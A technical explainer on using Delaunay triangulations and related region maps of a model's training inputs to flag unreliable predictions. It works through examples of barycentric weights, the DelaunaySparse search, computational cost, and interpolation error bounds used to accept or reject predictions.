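# Using maps of the training inputs, such as Delaunay triangulations, to flag unreliable predictions

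## What a region map is and what it can say about a prediction

A region map divides a learned model's input space into regions whose corners or centres are the training inputs (the inputs with known outputs from which the model learned). The usual map is the Delaunay triangulation, which joins the training inputs into triangles, or into their higher-dimensional equivalents when the model has more than two input variables. People in numerical modelling and machine learning use region maps to decide how far to trust a model's prediction for a new input, called a query. They find the region that contains the query, then look at the region's size and shape and the known outputs at its corners. To flag a prediction is to decide not to rely on it without further checking.

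Most of the direct evidence on these maps comes from surrogate models, which are fast learned substitutes for slow or expensive simulations or experiments. These models usually have only a handful of input variables. The geometry holds for any model with numerical inputs, but it is much less clear whether using the maps this way carries over to models with thousands of inputs.

### Why the model gives no sign

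A fitted model is a formula that returns a prediction for any numbers of the right kind, whether or not the training data held anything similar. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to predict, counts this as a drawback of the standard approach. In regression, where the output is a quantity such as the lift of a wing, the prediction is often a bare number with no measure of confidence. Classifiers normally do provide one, by computing a score for each class and passing the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. In the most common kind of network, those numbers move further from an even split as the query moves away from the training data, so the classifier appears more confident about unfamiliar inputs.

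Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the result in their title for classifiers built from rectified linear units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many polytopes, and inside each one every class score is a linear function plus a constant. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a polytope that extends to infinity, and stays in it. There the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to the distance, so for almost every direction the softmax drives the confidence in one class towards 1. (The proof assumes that no two classes have the same linear part in that polytope, which is a very mild condition.) No test that uses only the classifier's output can pick out these inputs.

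The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. It also does not cover radial-basis networks, whose units respond mainly near their centres. Hein and colleagues also show that, far from the data, these networks assign almost equal confidence to all classes.

For images, the problem comes instead from the features the network learns. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has the features that separate the two animals. They trained a standard image network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector that measured how far the network's internal features for the dogs lay from those for the training images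 scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features did not capture the difference. This is a decent argument for basing a check on something other than the model's confidence or features, but it isn't evidence that a map of raw pixels would have detected the dogs.

For each query, the model's user must either accept the prediction or flag it. Hendrickx and colleagues write this as a function that returns either the model's prediction or a rejection symbol, with a separate function, the rejector, making the choice. An ideal rejector would reject exactly those predictions whose error exceeds some tolerance. Computing it would require the true function, which would make the model unnecessary, so every practical rejector is a substitute for the ideal one. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes that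 a higher threshold leads to more rejections, so the user has to balance the reject rate against the error rate.

### A map of four training inputs

Take a model with two input variables and four training inputs: A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (1.2, 1.2). The true function is x² + y², so the recorded outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2.88.

The convex hull of the training inputs is the smallest convex set that contains them all, here the four-sided figure with corners A, B, D and C. Predicting at a point inside the hull, such as (0.25, 0.25), is interpolation, and predicting at a point outside it, such as (2, 2), is extrapolation. Queries outside the hull can be common even with two variables. *Learning Where to Look* (Opocher, 2026), an econometrics paper on estimating the effect of an intervention on units that did not receive it, uses property-tax data from the Democratic Republic of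 the Congo, with a sample of 80 properties standing for the known cases. Of the 5,750 other properties in the exercise, 819 lay outside the hull of those 80. The hull may also cover holes in the training support, which is the part of the input space from which training inputs are drawn.

Dividing the hull into smaller regions lets us say more about a query inside it. A simplex is the shape spanned by d+1 points in d dimensions that do not all lie in a flat of lower dimension. It is a triangle in the plane and a tetrahedron in space. A triangulation divides the hull into simplices that have the training inputs as corners and meet only along whole shared faces. There are usually many possible triangulations. The four-point example has two, one with a cut from B to C and the other with a cut from A to D.

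The Delaunay triangulation settles the choice with an empty-ball rule: the ball whose surface passes through all the corners of a simplex must have no training input in its interior. In the plane, this ball is the triangle's circumscribed circle. The circle for ABC has its centre at (0.5, 0.5) and a squared radius of 0.5. D is outside it, at a squared distance of 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 from the centre. The circle for BCD has a squared radius of about 0.56, and A is also outside, at a squared distance of about 0.90 from the centre. The other cut breaks the rule because the circle for ABD, which has its centre at (0.5, 0.7) and a squared radius of 0.74, contains C at a squared distance of 0.34 from the centre. ABC and BCD are therefore the Delaunay triangles.

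The rule tends to avoid long thin triangles. In the plane, it makes the smallest angle in the triangulation as large as possible (Pourya, Goujon and Unser, 2022, *Delaunay-Triangulation-Based Learning with Hessian Total-Variation Regularization*). Here that angle is 45 degrees, compared with about 35.5 degrees for the cut from A to D. More than one triangulation can satisfy the rule. If D were at (1, 1), all four points would lie on one circle and either cut would satisfy it. The usual guarantee of a single Delaunay triangulation therefore assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out such cases.

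A closely related map gives each training input its own region, called a Voronoi cell, which contains all points closer to that input than to any other training input. *The Geometry of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how the Delaunay triangulation has an edge between two training inputs whenever their Voronoi cells are adjacent. In the example, the cells of B and C share a border that runs from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.67, 0.67), the centres of the two circles above. This border separates the cells of A and D, so no edge joins A to D.

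A query inside a simplex can be written as a weighted average of the simplex's corners. These barycentric weights are non-negative and sum to one. For (0.25, 0.25) in ABC, they are 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C. The Delaunay interpolant applies the same weights to the outputs recorded at the corners, which gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 here, compared with a true value of 0.125.

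The other triangulation would give an error larger than 0.375. With the cut from A to D, the query would fall on that edge and the interpolated value would be 0.6. This is an instance of a theorem of Rajan's, cited in *Nonparametric Functional Approximation with Delaunay Triangulation* (Liu and Yin, 2019). Among all simplices that contain a given query and have training inputs as corners, the Delaunay simplex has the smallest average squared distance from the query to its corners, weighted by the barycentric coordinates. For the query above, that average is 0.375 in ABC and 0.475 under the other cut.

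Opocher proves a result about predictions that average recorded outputs using non-negative weights that sum to one and reproduce the query's position. Among these, the Delaunay weights give the smallest worst-case error if all one knows about the true function is a limit on its curvature. The proof can be pictured by lifting each training input to a height equal to its squared distance from the origin, so that all the inputs sit on a bowl. The plane through a triangle's three lifted corners meets the bowl in a curve directly above the triangle's circumscribed circle, and any other training input inside that circle would sit below the plane once lifted. Among triangles containing the query, one with no training inputs inside its circle therefore has the plane that passes closest above the bowl at the query.

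In the four-point example, the true function is the bowl itself, x² + y², which is a worst case among functions of its curvature. The interpolation error and the averaged squared distance are therefore both 0.375. If the true function were x + y, the map would be identical, but the interpolant would be exact at every query in the hull.

### Near, predictable, correct

People often confuse three questions about a doubtful prediction: whether the query is near the training inputs, whether the true function is predictable in that neighbourhood, and whether this particular model is correct there.

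A model can be wrong about a query that is near the data. The best-known examples are adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the classifier's label flips. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) explains them by supposing that realistic inputs occupy a thin surface within a space of many more dimensions. A classifier can be right everywhere on that surface and still be wrong a tiny step away from it, and there are many directions in which to step. A model can also be right far from the data. For example, one that has learned the true formula, x² + y², is exactly right at (2, 2), far outside the hull.

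Some regions are also unpredictable, in that the same input goes with different outputs, because the measurements are noisy or a variable that matters is missing. Individual predictions there will miss even if the training inputs are dense and the model is as good as any could be. Hendrickx and colleagues class this as ambiguity rejection, which also covers models too simple for the true function, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Their other category, novelty rejection, covers queries unlike the training data. It seems better to keep the two kinds of ambiguity separate when deciding what to do about a flag, since the remedies differ. More data near the query helps if the region is sparse, but does little for a model of the wrong form, which needs replacing. Neither more data nor a richer model removes noise from the thing being measured.

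A map built from the training inputs alone shows how near a query is to them. It shows whether the query lies in their hull, how far away the corners of its simplex are, and how stretched that simplex is. Opocher's worst-case error is half the curvature limit multiplied by the averaged squared distance to the corners. The map gives the distance but not the curvature limit. Without that limit, a user can rank queries by their worst-case error but cannot calculate how large it is.

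This restriction also applies to methods other than triangulation. In *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) review the direct formulas for uncertainty in linear regression, Gaussian processes and neural networks. They find that the formulas all measure the distance between the query's features and those of the training inputs, and that this distance is largely independent of the recorded outputs. A scale factor, calibrated on held-out data, converts the distance into an error estimate. Hendrickx and colleagues reach a similar view in their work on system design. They find that a rejector that shares no information with the model is typically useful only for detecting novel inputs, though it works with any model, including one already in service.

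The recorded outputs add some evidence about predictability. The interpolant rises by 1 for each unit of x or of y across triangle ABC, and by about 1.34 across BCD. This change of slope at the shared edge shows that the function bends, which nobody could have learned from the positions of the points alone. Repeated measurements at one input would give a rough estimate of the noise. But no finite set of outputs can rule out a narrow spike between the points unless one assumes a limit on how fast the function changes.

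The corner outputs can also be used to test the model's own output, which is the closest a map comes to checking whether the model is right. If a network returns 40 at (0.25, 0.25), where the corner outputs are 0, 1 and 1, the prediction warrants investigation. Smaller disagreements are harder to interpret. The Delaunay interpolant at that point is 0.5 and the true value is 0.125, so a model that matches the interpolant is wrong by 0.375, and a model that is exactly right disagrees with it by the same amount. Disagreement is a reason to check the prediction, but agreement is weak reassurance unless there is independent reason to think the interpolant is accurate in that region.

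### The triangulation as predictor and as checker

Much of the literature on Delaunay triangulation in machine learning uses the triangulation as the model itself, rather than to flag unreliable predictions. Liu and Yin's Delaunay triangulation learner triangulates the training inputs, gives each one an adjustable value, and fits those values to the recorded outputs while penalising sharp changes of slope between the triangles that meet at a point. The prediction is linear within each simplex inside the hull, and outside the hull the learner returns the output of the nearest training input. Pourya and colleagues triangulate a set of grid points instead, learn the values at those points, and also penalise changes of slope between neighbouring simplices. Both papers cover only problems with few input variables.

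When a triangulation is used as a checker, another model, perhaps a neural network, makes the prediction, and the triangulation is used only to decide whether to flag it. A checker is therefore judged by whether its flags fall on the other model's bad predictions, not by the size of its own errors, as a predictor would be. It might do this well even if it would predict less accurately than the other model.

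*Leveraging Interpolation Models and Error Bounds for Verifiable Scientific Machine Learning* (Chang, Gillette and Maulik, 2024) makes the main case for this use. The Delaunay interpolant needs no training and has no settings to tune, so it adds no modelling choices that would need verifying. Every value it gives traces back to at most d+1 training inputs, which an engineer can look up and inspect, and it comes with error bounds. The paper's case study predicts the lift-to-drag ratio of airfoils from images, by interpolating on a short list of features that a network extracts from each image. However, the interpolant and the model it checks usually rely on the same recorded outputs, so a wrong measurement at B could bias both in the same direction.

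Some models have a built-in check. One network from the 1990s, for example, attached a measure of reliability to each output. A separate checker has the advantage of working with a model that someone else trained, as long as the training inputs are available, and the training outputs too if the check uses them.

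## Building the map and finding the region around a query

To use the map on a prediction, the user needs the corners of the simplex that contains the query and the query's barycentric weights. The user chooses and rescales the input variables, merges duplicate training inputs, locates the simplex, and then solves a small set of linear equations for the weights. Ordinary software can build the whole triangulation and look up the query in it when there are two or three variables, but with ten the triangulation is usually too big to build, so the user has to search for the single simplex that contains the query.

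### Preparing the inputs

Voje, Palacios and Martins (2026), in *Wolf-Rayet stellar evolution models with improved treatment of the atmosphere*, simulated the late life of very massive stars. Their simulation needs the temperature, density and radius profiles of the star's atmosphere at every time step. A detailed atmosphere calculation is too slow to run that often, so they computed a set of atmospheres in advance and interpolated between them on a Delaunay triangulation. They used the triangulation to make predictions, but using one to check predictions requires the same preparation.

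They used three inputs: the temperature at a fixed depth, and the logarithms of the surface gravity and of the rate at which the star loses mass. They left out luminosity because it had very little effect on the temperature and density profiles and hardly changed over the period they modelled. It does affect the radius, which they corrected afterwards. Dropping a variable makes the map easier to build, but if the map is used to check queries, a query with a strange value of the dropped variable will look ordinary. It seems safest to drop only variables that barely affect the output or that cannot vary much in use.

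Voje and colleagues then rescaled the three variables so that all the precomputed atmospheres fitted inside a unit cube. Rescaling matters because the empty-ball rule depends on distances, which depend on units. Suppose four training inputs lie at (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −0.8) and (0, 0.8), and the second variable is a length in metres. The Delaunay triangulation has an edge between the last two points, which are 1.6 apart, and none between the first two, which are 2 apart. If the lengths are in centimetres, the last two points are 160 apart and the edge runs between the first two instead. For a query at (0.5, 0.1) in the original units, this change replaces (0, −0.8) with (−1, 0) as a corner of the surrounding triangle.

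The software gives no warning when this happens. Stretching an axis changes which training inputs count as a query's neighbours, but not whether the query lies inside the convex hull or what the weights are within a given simplex. Scaling every variable to the same range removes the dependence on units, but it still involves a judgement about what counts as near. One outlying training input can squeeze all the others together, and a variable with little influence on the output counts as much towards distance as one that dominates it. Scaling each variable by how strongly the output responds to it would be better in principle, but it requires estimating that response.

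Duplicates need merging because two training inputs at the same position cannot both be corners of a simplex with nonzero volume. If their outputs agree, one of them can be deleted. If the outputs differ, averaging them is reasonable, but the spread is worth keeping because it may reflect noise or a dropped variable in which the inputs differed.

### The equations for the weights

Once the simplex is known, the weights follow from d+1 linear equations, one for each input variable and one that makes the weights sum to 1. For the query (0.25, 0.25) in triangle ABC of the four-point example, with A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1), they are:

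- first variable: 0 × w_A + 1 × w_B + 0 × w_C = 0.25
- second variable: 0 × w_A + 0 × w_B + 1 × w_C = 0.25
- sum: w_A + w_B + w_C = 1

The first two equations give w_B = 0.25 and w_C = 0.25, and the sum leaves w_A = 0.5.

Measuring everything from one corner eliminates an equation. The columns of the matrix are then the d edges from that corner to the others, and the right-hand side is the query minus the corner. In their 2024 paper on verifiable machine learning, Chang and colleagues give the right-hand side as the query alone, which is correct only if the chosen corner is at the origin, as A is here. Code based on the paper needs to subtract the corner from the query.

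The equations have a solution for any query and any simplex with nonzero volume, but the weights are all non-negative only if the simplex contains the query. In triangle BCD, with D = (1.2, 1.2), the same query has weights of about 0.68 for B, 0.68 for C and −0.36 for D. The negative weight for D means that the query is outside BCD, on the other side of edge BC from D, so the search for the triangle that contains it should continue across that edge.

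### The size of the full triangulation

Standard programs build every simplex in the triangulation. For higher dimensions, Matlab, SciPy and R usually use Quickhull. It lifts the training inputs onto a bowl-shaped surface, computes the convex hull of the lifted points, and projects the underside of that hull back down to get the triangulation.

The number of simplices becomes a problem as the input dimension d grows. Chang, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Multivariate Interpolation in Arbitrary Dimension*, state that in the worst case it grows like n to the power d/2, where n is the number of training inputs and the exponent is rounded up to a whole number. The exponent is 1 in two dimensions, 2 in three or four, and 4 in eight. For 1,000 training inputs, the worst case is therefore on the order of a thousand simplices in two dimensions and a trillion in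 eight, before a constant factor that depends on d.

Most data sets produce triangulations much smaller than the worst case. *Revisiting Random Points* (2022) shows that, for random points, the expected size of the triangulation grows only linearly with the number of points n. But the constant factor still grows steeply with the dimension d, and *Active Nearest Neighbor Regression Through Delaunay Refinement* (2022) describes the general growth with dimension as exponential.

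On a regular grid, the number of simplices grows quickly with the number of variables. One valid Delaunay triangulation cuts each grid cell into one simplex for every possible ordering of the axes, which makes 2 triangles per cell in two dimensions, 6 tetrahedra in three, and 40,320 simplices in eight. A grid with three values of each of eight variables has 6,561 points and 256 cells, so it has about 10 million simplices. With ten variables, there are 59,049 points and about 3.7 billion simplices.

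In their 2018 paper, Chang and colleagues doubt that any of the programs they reviewed for computing the full triangulation can handle more than eight dimensions on large data sets. In their conference slides, they put the limit lower, at five or six dimensions for data sets of moderate size.

One response is to build only part of the map. *Active Nearest Neighbor Regression* finds Delaunay simplices by taking a random walk along the boundaries of Voronoi cells. This works well for choosing where to sample next, which is the method's purpose, but checking a prediction requires the specific simplex that contains the query, and a random sample may not include it.

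### How DelaunaySparse finds one simplex

DelaunaySparse, the software based on the 2018 algorithm, constructs simplices one at a time until it reaches the one that contains the query.

The method builds a first simplex starting from one training input, preferably the one nearest the query. It then adds points one by one, each time choosing the point that gives the smallest ball with all the chosen points on its surface. No training input can lie inside that ball, because choosing that input instead would have given a smaller ball. After d additions, the chosen points are the corners of a Delaunay simplex.

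At each step of the walk, the program solves for the query's weights in the current simplex and stops if none is negative. Otherwise it drops the corner with the most negative weight. The remaining d corners span a facet (an edge in the plane, a triangle in space), and the query lies beyond it. The program then scans the training inputs on the query's side of the facet for one where the ball through that point and the facet's corners has no other training inputs inside it. It keeps a candidate and replaces it whenever another point falls inside the candidate's ball, so one pass through the data is enough. If there are no training inputs on that side, the facet is part of the hull's boundary and the query lies outside the hull. The program can then move the query to the nearest point of the hull and continue from there.

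In the four-point example, starting from D shows more of the walk than starting from A, which leads straight to ABC. B and C tie as the nearest training inputs to D, so suppose the program takes B. The circle through D, B and C is smaller than the one through D, B and A, so the starting triangle is BCD. The weight of D for the query (0.25, 0.25) is −0.36, so the program drops D and keeps the edge BC. A is the only training input on the other side of that edge, so the next triangle is ABC. All its weights are positive, so the walk ends after one step.

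A walk like this can loop in an arbitrary triangulation, but Edelsbrunner proved that it cannot in a Delaunay triangulation. His proof uses the squared distance from the query to the centre of the simplex's ball, minus the ball's squared radius. This quantity falls at every step, so the walk never returns to a simplex it has left. In the example it falls from about −0.20 in BCD to −0.375 in ABC. Apart from its sign, the final value is the weighted average squared distance from the query to the corners, which is the distance term in Opocher's worst-case error. The search therefore produces one of the most useful numbers for a checker without extra computation.

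### The same search as a linear program

A linear program finds the best value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Mueller, Murphy and Tasissa (2024), in *Locality Regularized Reconstruction*, set out the version that locates a Delaunay simplex. Lift every training input x to the height ‖x‖², its squared distance from the origin. Then look for the plane that passes as high as possible above the query without rising above any lifted point:

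maximise c · q + z, subject to c · x_i + z ≤ ‖x_i‖² for every training input x_i

Here q is the query, c holds the plane's d slopes and z is its height at the origin. There are d+1 unknowns and n constraints. The best plane touches the lifted corners of the simplex that contains the query, so the corners are the training inputs whose constraints hold with equality.

For the query (0.25, 0.25), the best plane has slope 1 in both directions and height 0 at the origin. It touches the lifted A, B and C and passes under the lifted D, where the plane's height is 2.4 and the lifted point's is 2.88. At the query, its height is 0.5. The plane through the lifted B, C and D also satisfies every constraint, but its height at the query is about 0.33. Walking from BCD to ABC replaces one touching point with another and raises the plane at the query. The simplex method, the classic method for solving linear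 programs, works the same way.

A user with a good linear-programming solver can find the simplex without special software. The solver also needs to handle queries outside the hull, where the linear program has no finite maximum.

### Cost per query and running times

In the 2018 analysis, building the starting simplex takes time of order nd⁴ and each step of the walk takes time of order nd³, so the total depends on the number of steps. *A Sub-linear Time Algorithm for Approximating k-Nearest-Neighbor with Full Quality Guarantee* (2020) cites an expected time of order n^(1/d) for a related walk that follows a straight line across the triangulation. For 32,000 training inputs in the plane, n^(1/d) is about 179. Starting next to the query avoids most of the walk, and the walks in the 2018 experiments visited about three triangles on average.

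Those experiments used random points in a unit cube, a desktop processor and 20 runs for each setting. The table gives the averages for a single query.

| Input variables | Simplices visited, n = 2,000 | Simplices visited, n = 32,000 | Seconds, n = 2,000 | Seconds, n = 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 27.0 |
| 8 | 24 | 23 | 0.2 | 37.9 |
| 32 | 95 | 150 | 1.4 | 101.1 |
| 64 | 172 | 281 | 13.2 | 349.1 |

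A walk across three triangles should take far less than the 27 seconds recorded in the plane. Almost all of that time must have gone on something else, and the paper names a likely cause. The program also computed the diameter of the data set, which requires comparing every pair of training inputs. Sixteen times as many inputs make 256 times as many pairs, and the time in the plane rose about 270-fold. With 64 variables it rose only about 26-fold, roughly as expected from 16 times the data and a walk 1.6 times as long. We can therefore learn little about the search itself from the low-dimensional timings, but the high-dimensional ones probably reflect it fairly well.

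A checker in regular use would need to compute the diameter only once. The paper's tests with five variables and 32,000 training inputs give some idea of how long the remaining work takes. The program took 35.7 seconds for 32 scattered queries and 79.1 seconds for 1,024, or about 0.04 seconds for each additional query. When the queries were close together, 1,024 took 35.2 seconds, because many fell in simplices the program had already found. This is still slow compared with the model being checked. Chang and colleagues (2024) say the Delaunay approach needs considerably more computation per prediction than many comparable neural networks.

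Mueller and colleagues timed DelaunaySparse against the linear program on random training inputs, with 50 queries inside the hull. Both methods' times grew at about the same rate with the number of training inputs, but DelaunaySparse slowed down noticeably more as the number of input variables increased. They were interested only in speed, so they did not check that each method returned the right corners. Their solver for the linear program was also approximate. The linear program still looks worth trying for a checker with many input variables.

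To check correctness, the 2018 paper compared the algorithm with Quickhull on more than 10,000 data sets with up to four variables and 800 training inputs. The results matched to within rounding error whenever the Delaunay triangulation was unique. Chang, Watson and colleagues (2020) released serial and parallel versions of the code in *Algorithm 1012*, and the current release also has Python and C interfaces.

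### Grids and redundant variables

Real data sets often violate the general-position condition for a unique Delaunay triangulation, because engineers often run simulations on a grid. All 2^d corners of a grid cell lie on the same sphere. With eight variables, a cell has 256 corners but a simplex has only nine vertices, so the cell can be divided into simplices in more than one way.

With the linear program, the failure produces too many corners, since the best plane touches every lifted point on the shared ball. Some solvers may stop altogether. DelaunaySparse picks one valid simplex arbitrarily. As a result, two neighbouring queries may get simplices from different Delaunay triangulations, and the interpolant can jump between the queries.

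The choice can greatly affect a check that uses the corner outputs. If D moves to (1, 1) and the true function is xy, the recorded outputs are 0 at A, B and C and 1 at D. At the centre of the square, the interpolated value is 0 with the cut from B to C and 0.5 with the cut from A to D, while the true value is 0.25. The weighted average squared distance to the corners is 0.5 under either cut. In general, this distance is the same for all simplices that share a ball, so a flag based on it does not depend on the choice.

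Shifting every training input by a tiny random amount makes the triangulation unique. The choice of triangulation is still arbitrary, but it stays the same from one query to the next if the user shifts the points once and reuses them.

If all the training inputs lie in a flat of lower dimension, for instance because one variable never changes or is always the sum of two others, every simplex has zero volume and no triangulation exists. DelaunaySparse detects this while growing the starting simplex, when adding any remaining point would leave the simplex flat. Removing the redundant variable fixes the problem, but it is sensible to check that variable separately, because a query that breaks the old pattern, say with a new value of the variable that never changed, should be flagged.

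### Nearly flat simplices

Almost flat simplices are harder to notice. In the plane they occur mostly along the edge of the hull, but in three dimensions they can occur anywhere, since four points spaced around the equator of an empty ball span almost no volume.

The weights in a nearly flat simplex are very sensitive to the query's position. In a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.01), moving the query up by 0.005 raises the third corner's weight by 0.5. If the outputs at the corners differ, the interpolated value changes with the weights, and so does any comparison between it and the model's prediction. Mueller and colleagues prove a bound on how much the weights can change in their own method. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of the matrix of corner positions, which approaches zero as the simplex flattens. The same singular value also appears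 in the usual bound on the interpolation error.

DelaunaySparse rejects a starting simplex if the ratio of its smallest to its largest singular value is below about 10⁻⁸, and during the walk it ignores points that lie almost in the same hyperplane as the current facet. These checks guard against numerical errors, but they still allow simplices that are far too thin for a trustworthy comparison. A checker should therefore record the ratio for each query and apply a stricter limit.

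A poor arrangement of training inputs may show only in the final result. In the stellar simulation, the computed path of the star's temperature and brightness reversed direction near the end. Voje and colleagues attributed this to numerical artifacts from the arrangement of their precomputed atmospheres, even though they had extended the set to enclose almost the whole path.

### Keeping the training data

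DelaunaySparse has to keep the training inputs in memory because it scans them again for every query, whereas a trained network can run without its training data. It still uses little memory for a triangulation method, because it can discard every simplex that contains no query. In the 2018 analysis, memory use grows in proportion to nd, where n is the number of training inputs and d is the number of variables, plus a similar amount for the queries and their results. At eight bytes per number, 32,000 training inputs with 64 variables take about 16 megabytes. A million inputs with a thousand variables would take 8 gigabytes, though at that size the running time would be a bigger obstacle than the memory.

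Privacy may be the more serious problem where training inputs describe people. The corners of a simplex are training records, so a medical checker that displayed them would show the user the measurements of up to d+1 patients. Returning only the weights or a distance reveals less, but someone who can submit many queries might still work out where the training inputs lie. An organisation that cannot release its training data could run the checker on its own server, return only the flag and limit the number of queries. The user then could not inspect the corners.

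## Estimating the model's error inside a region

Once a program has found the simplex around a query, the outputs recorded at its corners give the Delaunay interpolant, a second prediction to compare with the model's. How useful that comparison is depends on how wrong the interpolant can be. If the true function is smooth, the interpolant's error has a mathematical limit, which can sometimes be used to prove that the model is wrong.

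### The error bound term by term

Lux, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Interpolation of Sparse High-Dimensional Data*, proved a bound for linear interpolation in a simplex with any number of input variables d. Chang and colleagues use it in their 2024 paper on verifiable machine learning. It measures everything from one corner of the simplex, usually the corner nearest the query:

error ≤ γr²/2 + √d · γk²r/(2σ)

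- r is the distance from the query to that corner.
- k is the length of the longest edge that starts at that corner.
- σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the edges from that corner. It is close to zero when the simplex is nearly flat.
- γ is the Lipschitz constant of the true function's gradient, meaning that the gradient at two points can differ by at most γ times the distance between them.

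The first term comes from treating the function as linear near the corner. If we knew the true gradient there and used it to extrapolate to the query, the error would be at most γr²/2.

The second term is needed because the interpolant uses the gradient of the plane through the corner outputs, which may differ from the true gradient. The plane and the function have the same values at both ends of every edge, and the function's slope can change only at a limited rate. Their slopes along an edge of length ℓ can therefore differ by at most γℓ/2 at the corner. Lux and colleagues combine these d limits to bound the difference between the two gradients by √d · γk²/(2σ), then multiply this bound by the distance r. Dividing by σ accounts for the simplex's shape. When the edges all point in nearly the same direction, the slopes along them give little information about the slope across them, so small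 errors along the edges can produce a large error in the gradient.

Suppose the query is (0.25, 0.25) in triangle ABC, with A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1), and the true function is x² + y². The gradient is (2x, 2y), so γ is 2. Measured from A, r² is 0.125, and k and σ are both 1. The first term is 0.125 and the second is 0.5, so the bound is 0.625. The actual error, as before, is 0.375.

If we shrink the triangle tenfold and keep the query at the same relative position, the error falls to 0.00375 and the bound to 0.00625. Both fall a hundredfold because, for a triangle of fixed shape, both are proportional to the square of its size. Moving the query closer to a corner of a fixed triangle helps less, because the second term then falls only in proportion to r.

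The bound holds whichever corner we measure from, but its value can change a lot. In the original triangle, the bound measured from B is about 4.24, almost seven times the bound measured from A. A program can calculate the bound from every corner and keep the smallest result.

Chang and colleagues state the condition on γ separately for each component of the gradient, but the proof needs a limit on how fast the whole gradient changes. The componentwise constant can be too small by a factor of up to √d. For the function (x + y)²/2, each component changes at a rate of at most √2, but the whole gradient can change at a rate of 2. When γ comes from knowledge of the problem, it should be the limit for the whole gradient.

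### A tighter bound for queries inside the simplex

Opocher's worst-case error is a better choice when the query is inside the simplex. It is half the curvature limit γ times the weighted average squared distance from the query to the corners, so it needs the same γ but no singular values. We can derive it by extrapolating linearly from the query to each corner, using the true gradient at the query. Each corner's output differs from this linear estimate by at most γ/2 times the squared distance. When we average over the corners with the barycentric weights, the slope terms cancel because the weighted average of the corners is the query itself, which leaves only the averaged squared-distance terms.

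This bound is never larger than the one from Lux and colleagues. For x² + y² and its higher-dimensional versions, the interpolation error equals the averaged squared distance, so any valid bound must be at least that large. Both bounds scale with γ, so the comparison holds for other functions.

The table compares the two bounds for three queries, all with the true function x² + y². The thin triangle has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.01), and its query is at (0.5, 0.005).

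| Triangle | Interpolant | True value | Actual error | Averaged-distance bound | Bound of Lux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| ABC shrunk tenfold | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.00625 |
| Thin triangle | 0.3751 | 0.2500 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 | 0.1251 |

The query in the thin triangle is only 0.005 away from a training input, but the interpolant is wrong by 0.125 because half of its weight is on the two distant corners. Copying the output of the nearest training input, 0.2501, would have been far more accurate. Both bounds flag the interpolant's error, but a check based only on the distance to the nearest training input would not.

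The thin triangle also shows that the bound of Lux and colleagues can be almost exact for a query that a checker would meet in practice. Their own example of an exact bound uses a point outside the simplex. With two inputs and triangle ABC, that point is (−0.5, −0.5).

*Error estimates for the interpolation and approximation of gradients and vector fields* (2025) credits Waldron with a result like Opocher's on the optimality of Delaunay triangulations. The result does not extend to higher-degree polynomial interpolants, which could follow a curved function more closely.

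Every bound so far assumes that the recorded outputs are exact. If each output may be wrong by up to ε, the interpolant may be wrong by up to ε more, since its weights are non-negative and sum to one. Adding data shrinks the simplices but does not reduce ε. Lux and colleagues saw this when they interpolated the cosine of the distance from the origin in two dimensions. With exact outputs, the interpolant's error fell steadily as the number of training inputs rose from 8 to 8,192. When they perturbed each output by up to 10%, the interpolant stopped converging to the true function, while a neural network trained on the same data kept improving on average.

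When they repeated the test with 20 input variables, increasing the number of training inputs from 32 to 8,192 brought no apparent improvement for either method, with or without noise. The terms of the bound help explain the result for the interpolant. In two dimensions, r, k and σ shrank together, but in 20 dimensions the longest edge k hardly shortened while σ fell, so the simplices stayed large and became more distorted.

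### From the interpolant's error to the model's

Let m be the model's prediction, p the interpolant, f the true value and E a valid bound on the interpolant's error. The true value then lies between p − E and p + E, and the triangle inequality limits the model's error on both sides:

|m − p| − E ≤ |m − f| ≤ |m − p| + E

The model's error is at most the bound plus the model's disagreement with the interpolant, and at least that disagreement minus the bound. The inequality doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to a neural network, a decision tree or a hand-written formula.

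Suppose the model returns 0.1 in the triangle shrunk tenfold, where the interpolant is 0.005 and E is 0.00625. The disagreement is 0.095, so the model's error must be between 0.08875 and 0.10125. The true error is 0.09875. Comparing the model with the interpolant therefore proves that the model is wrong, and shows by roughly how much, without running the simulation at the query.

The same prediction of 0.1 at (0.25, 0.25) in the full-size triangle is much harder to judge. The disagreement is 0.4 and E is 0.625, so the lower limit on the error is negative and the upper limit is 1.025. The user learns almost nothing from these limits, although the model's actual error is only 0.025. The averaged-distance bound of 0.375 is slightly more informative, giving limits of 0.025 and 0.775.

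A user who can tolerate an error of up to t can therefore accept a prediction when |m − p| + E is at most t, and reject it when |m − p| − E is greater than t. Otherwise, the comparison is inconclusive. If E is greater than t, the comparison cannot certify any prediction, even a perfect one. With a tolerance of 0.05, for instance, the full-size triangle is too big to certify any prediction at (0.25, 0.25). Adding training inputs nearby would help, whereas improving the model would not.

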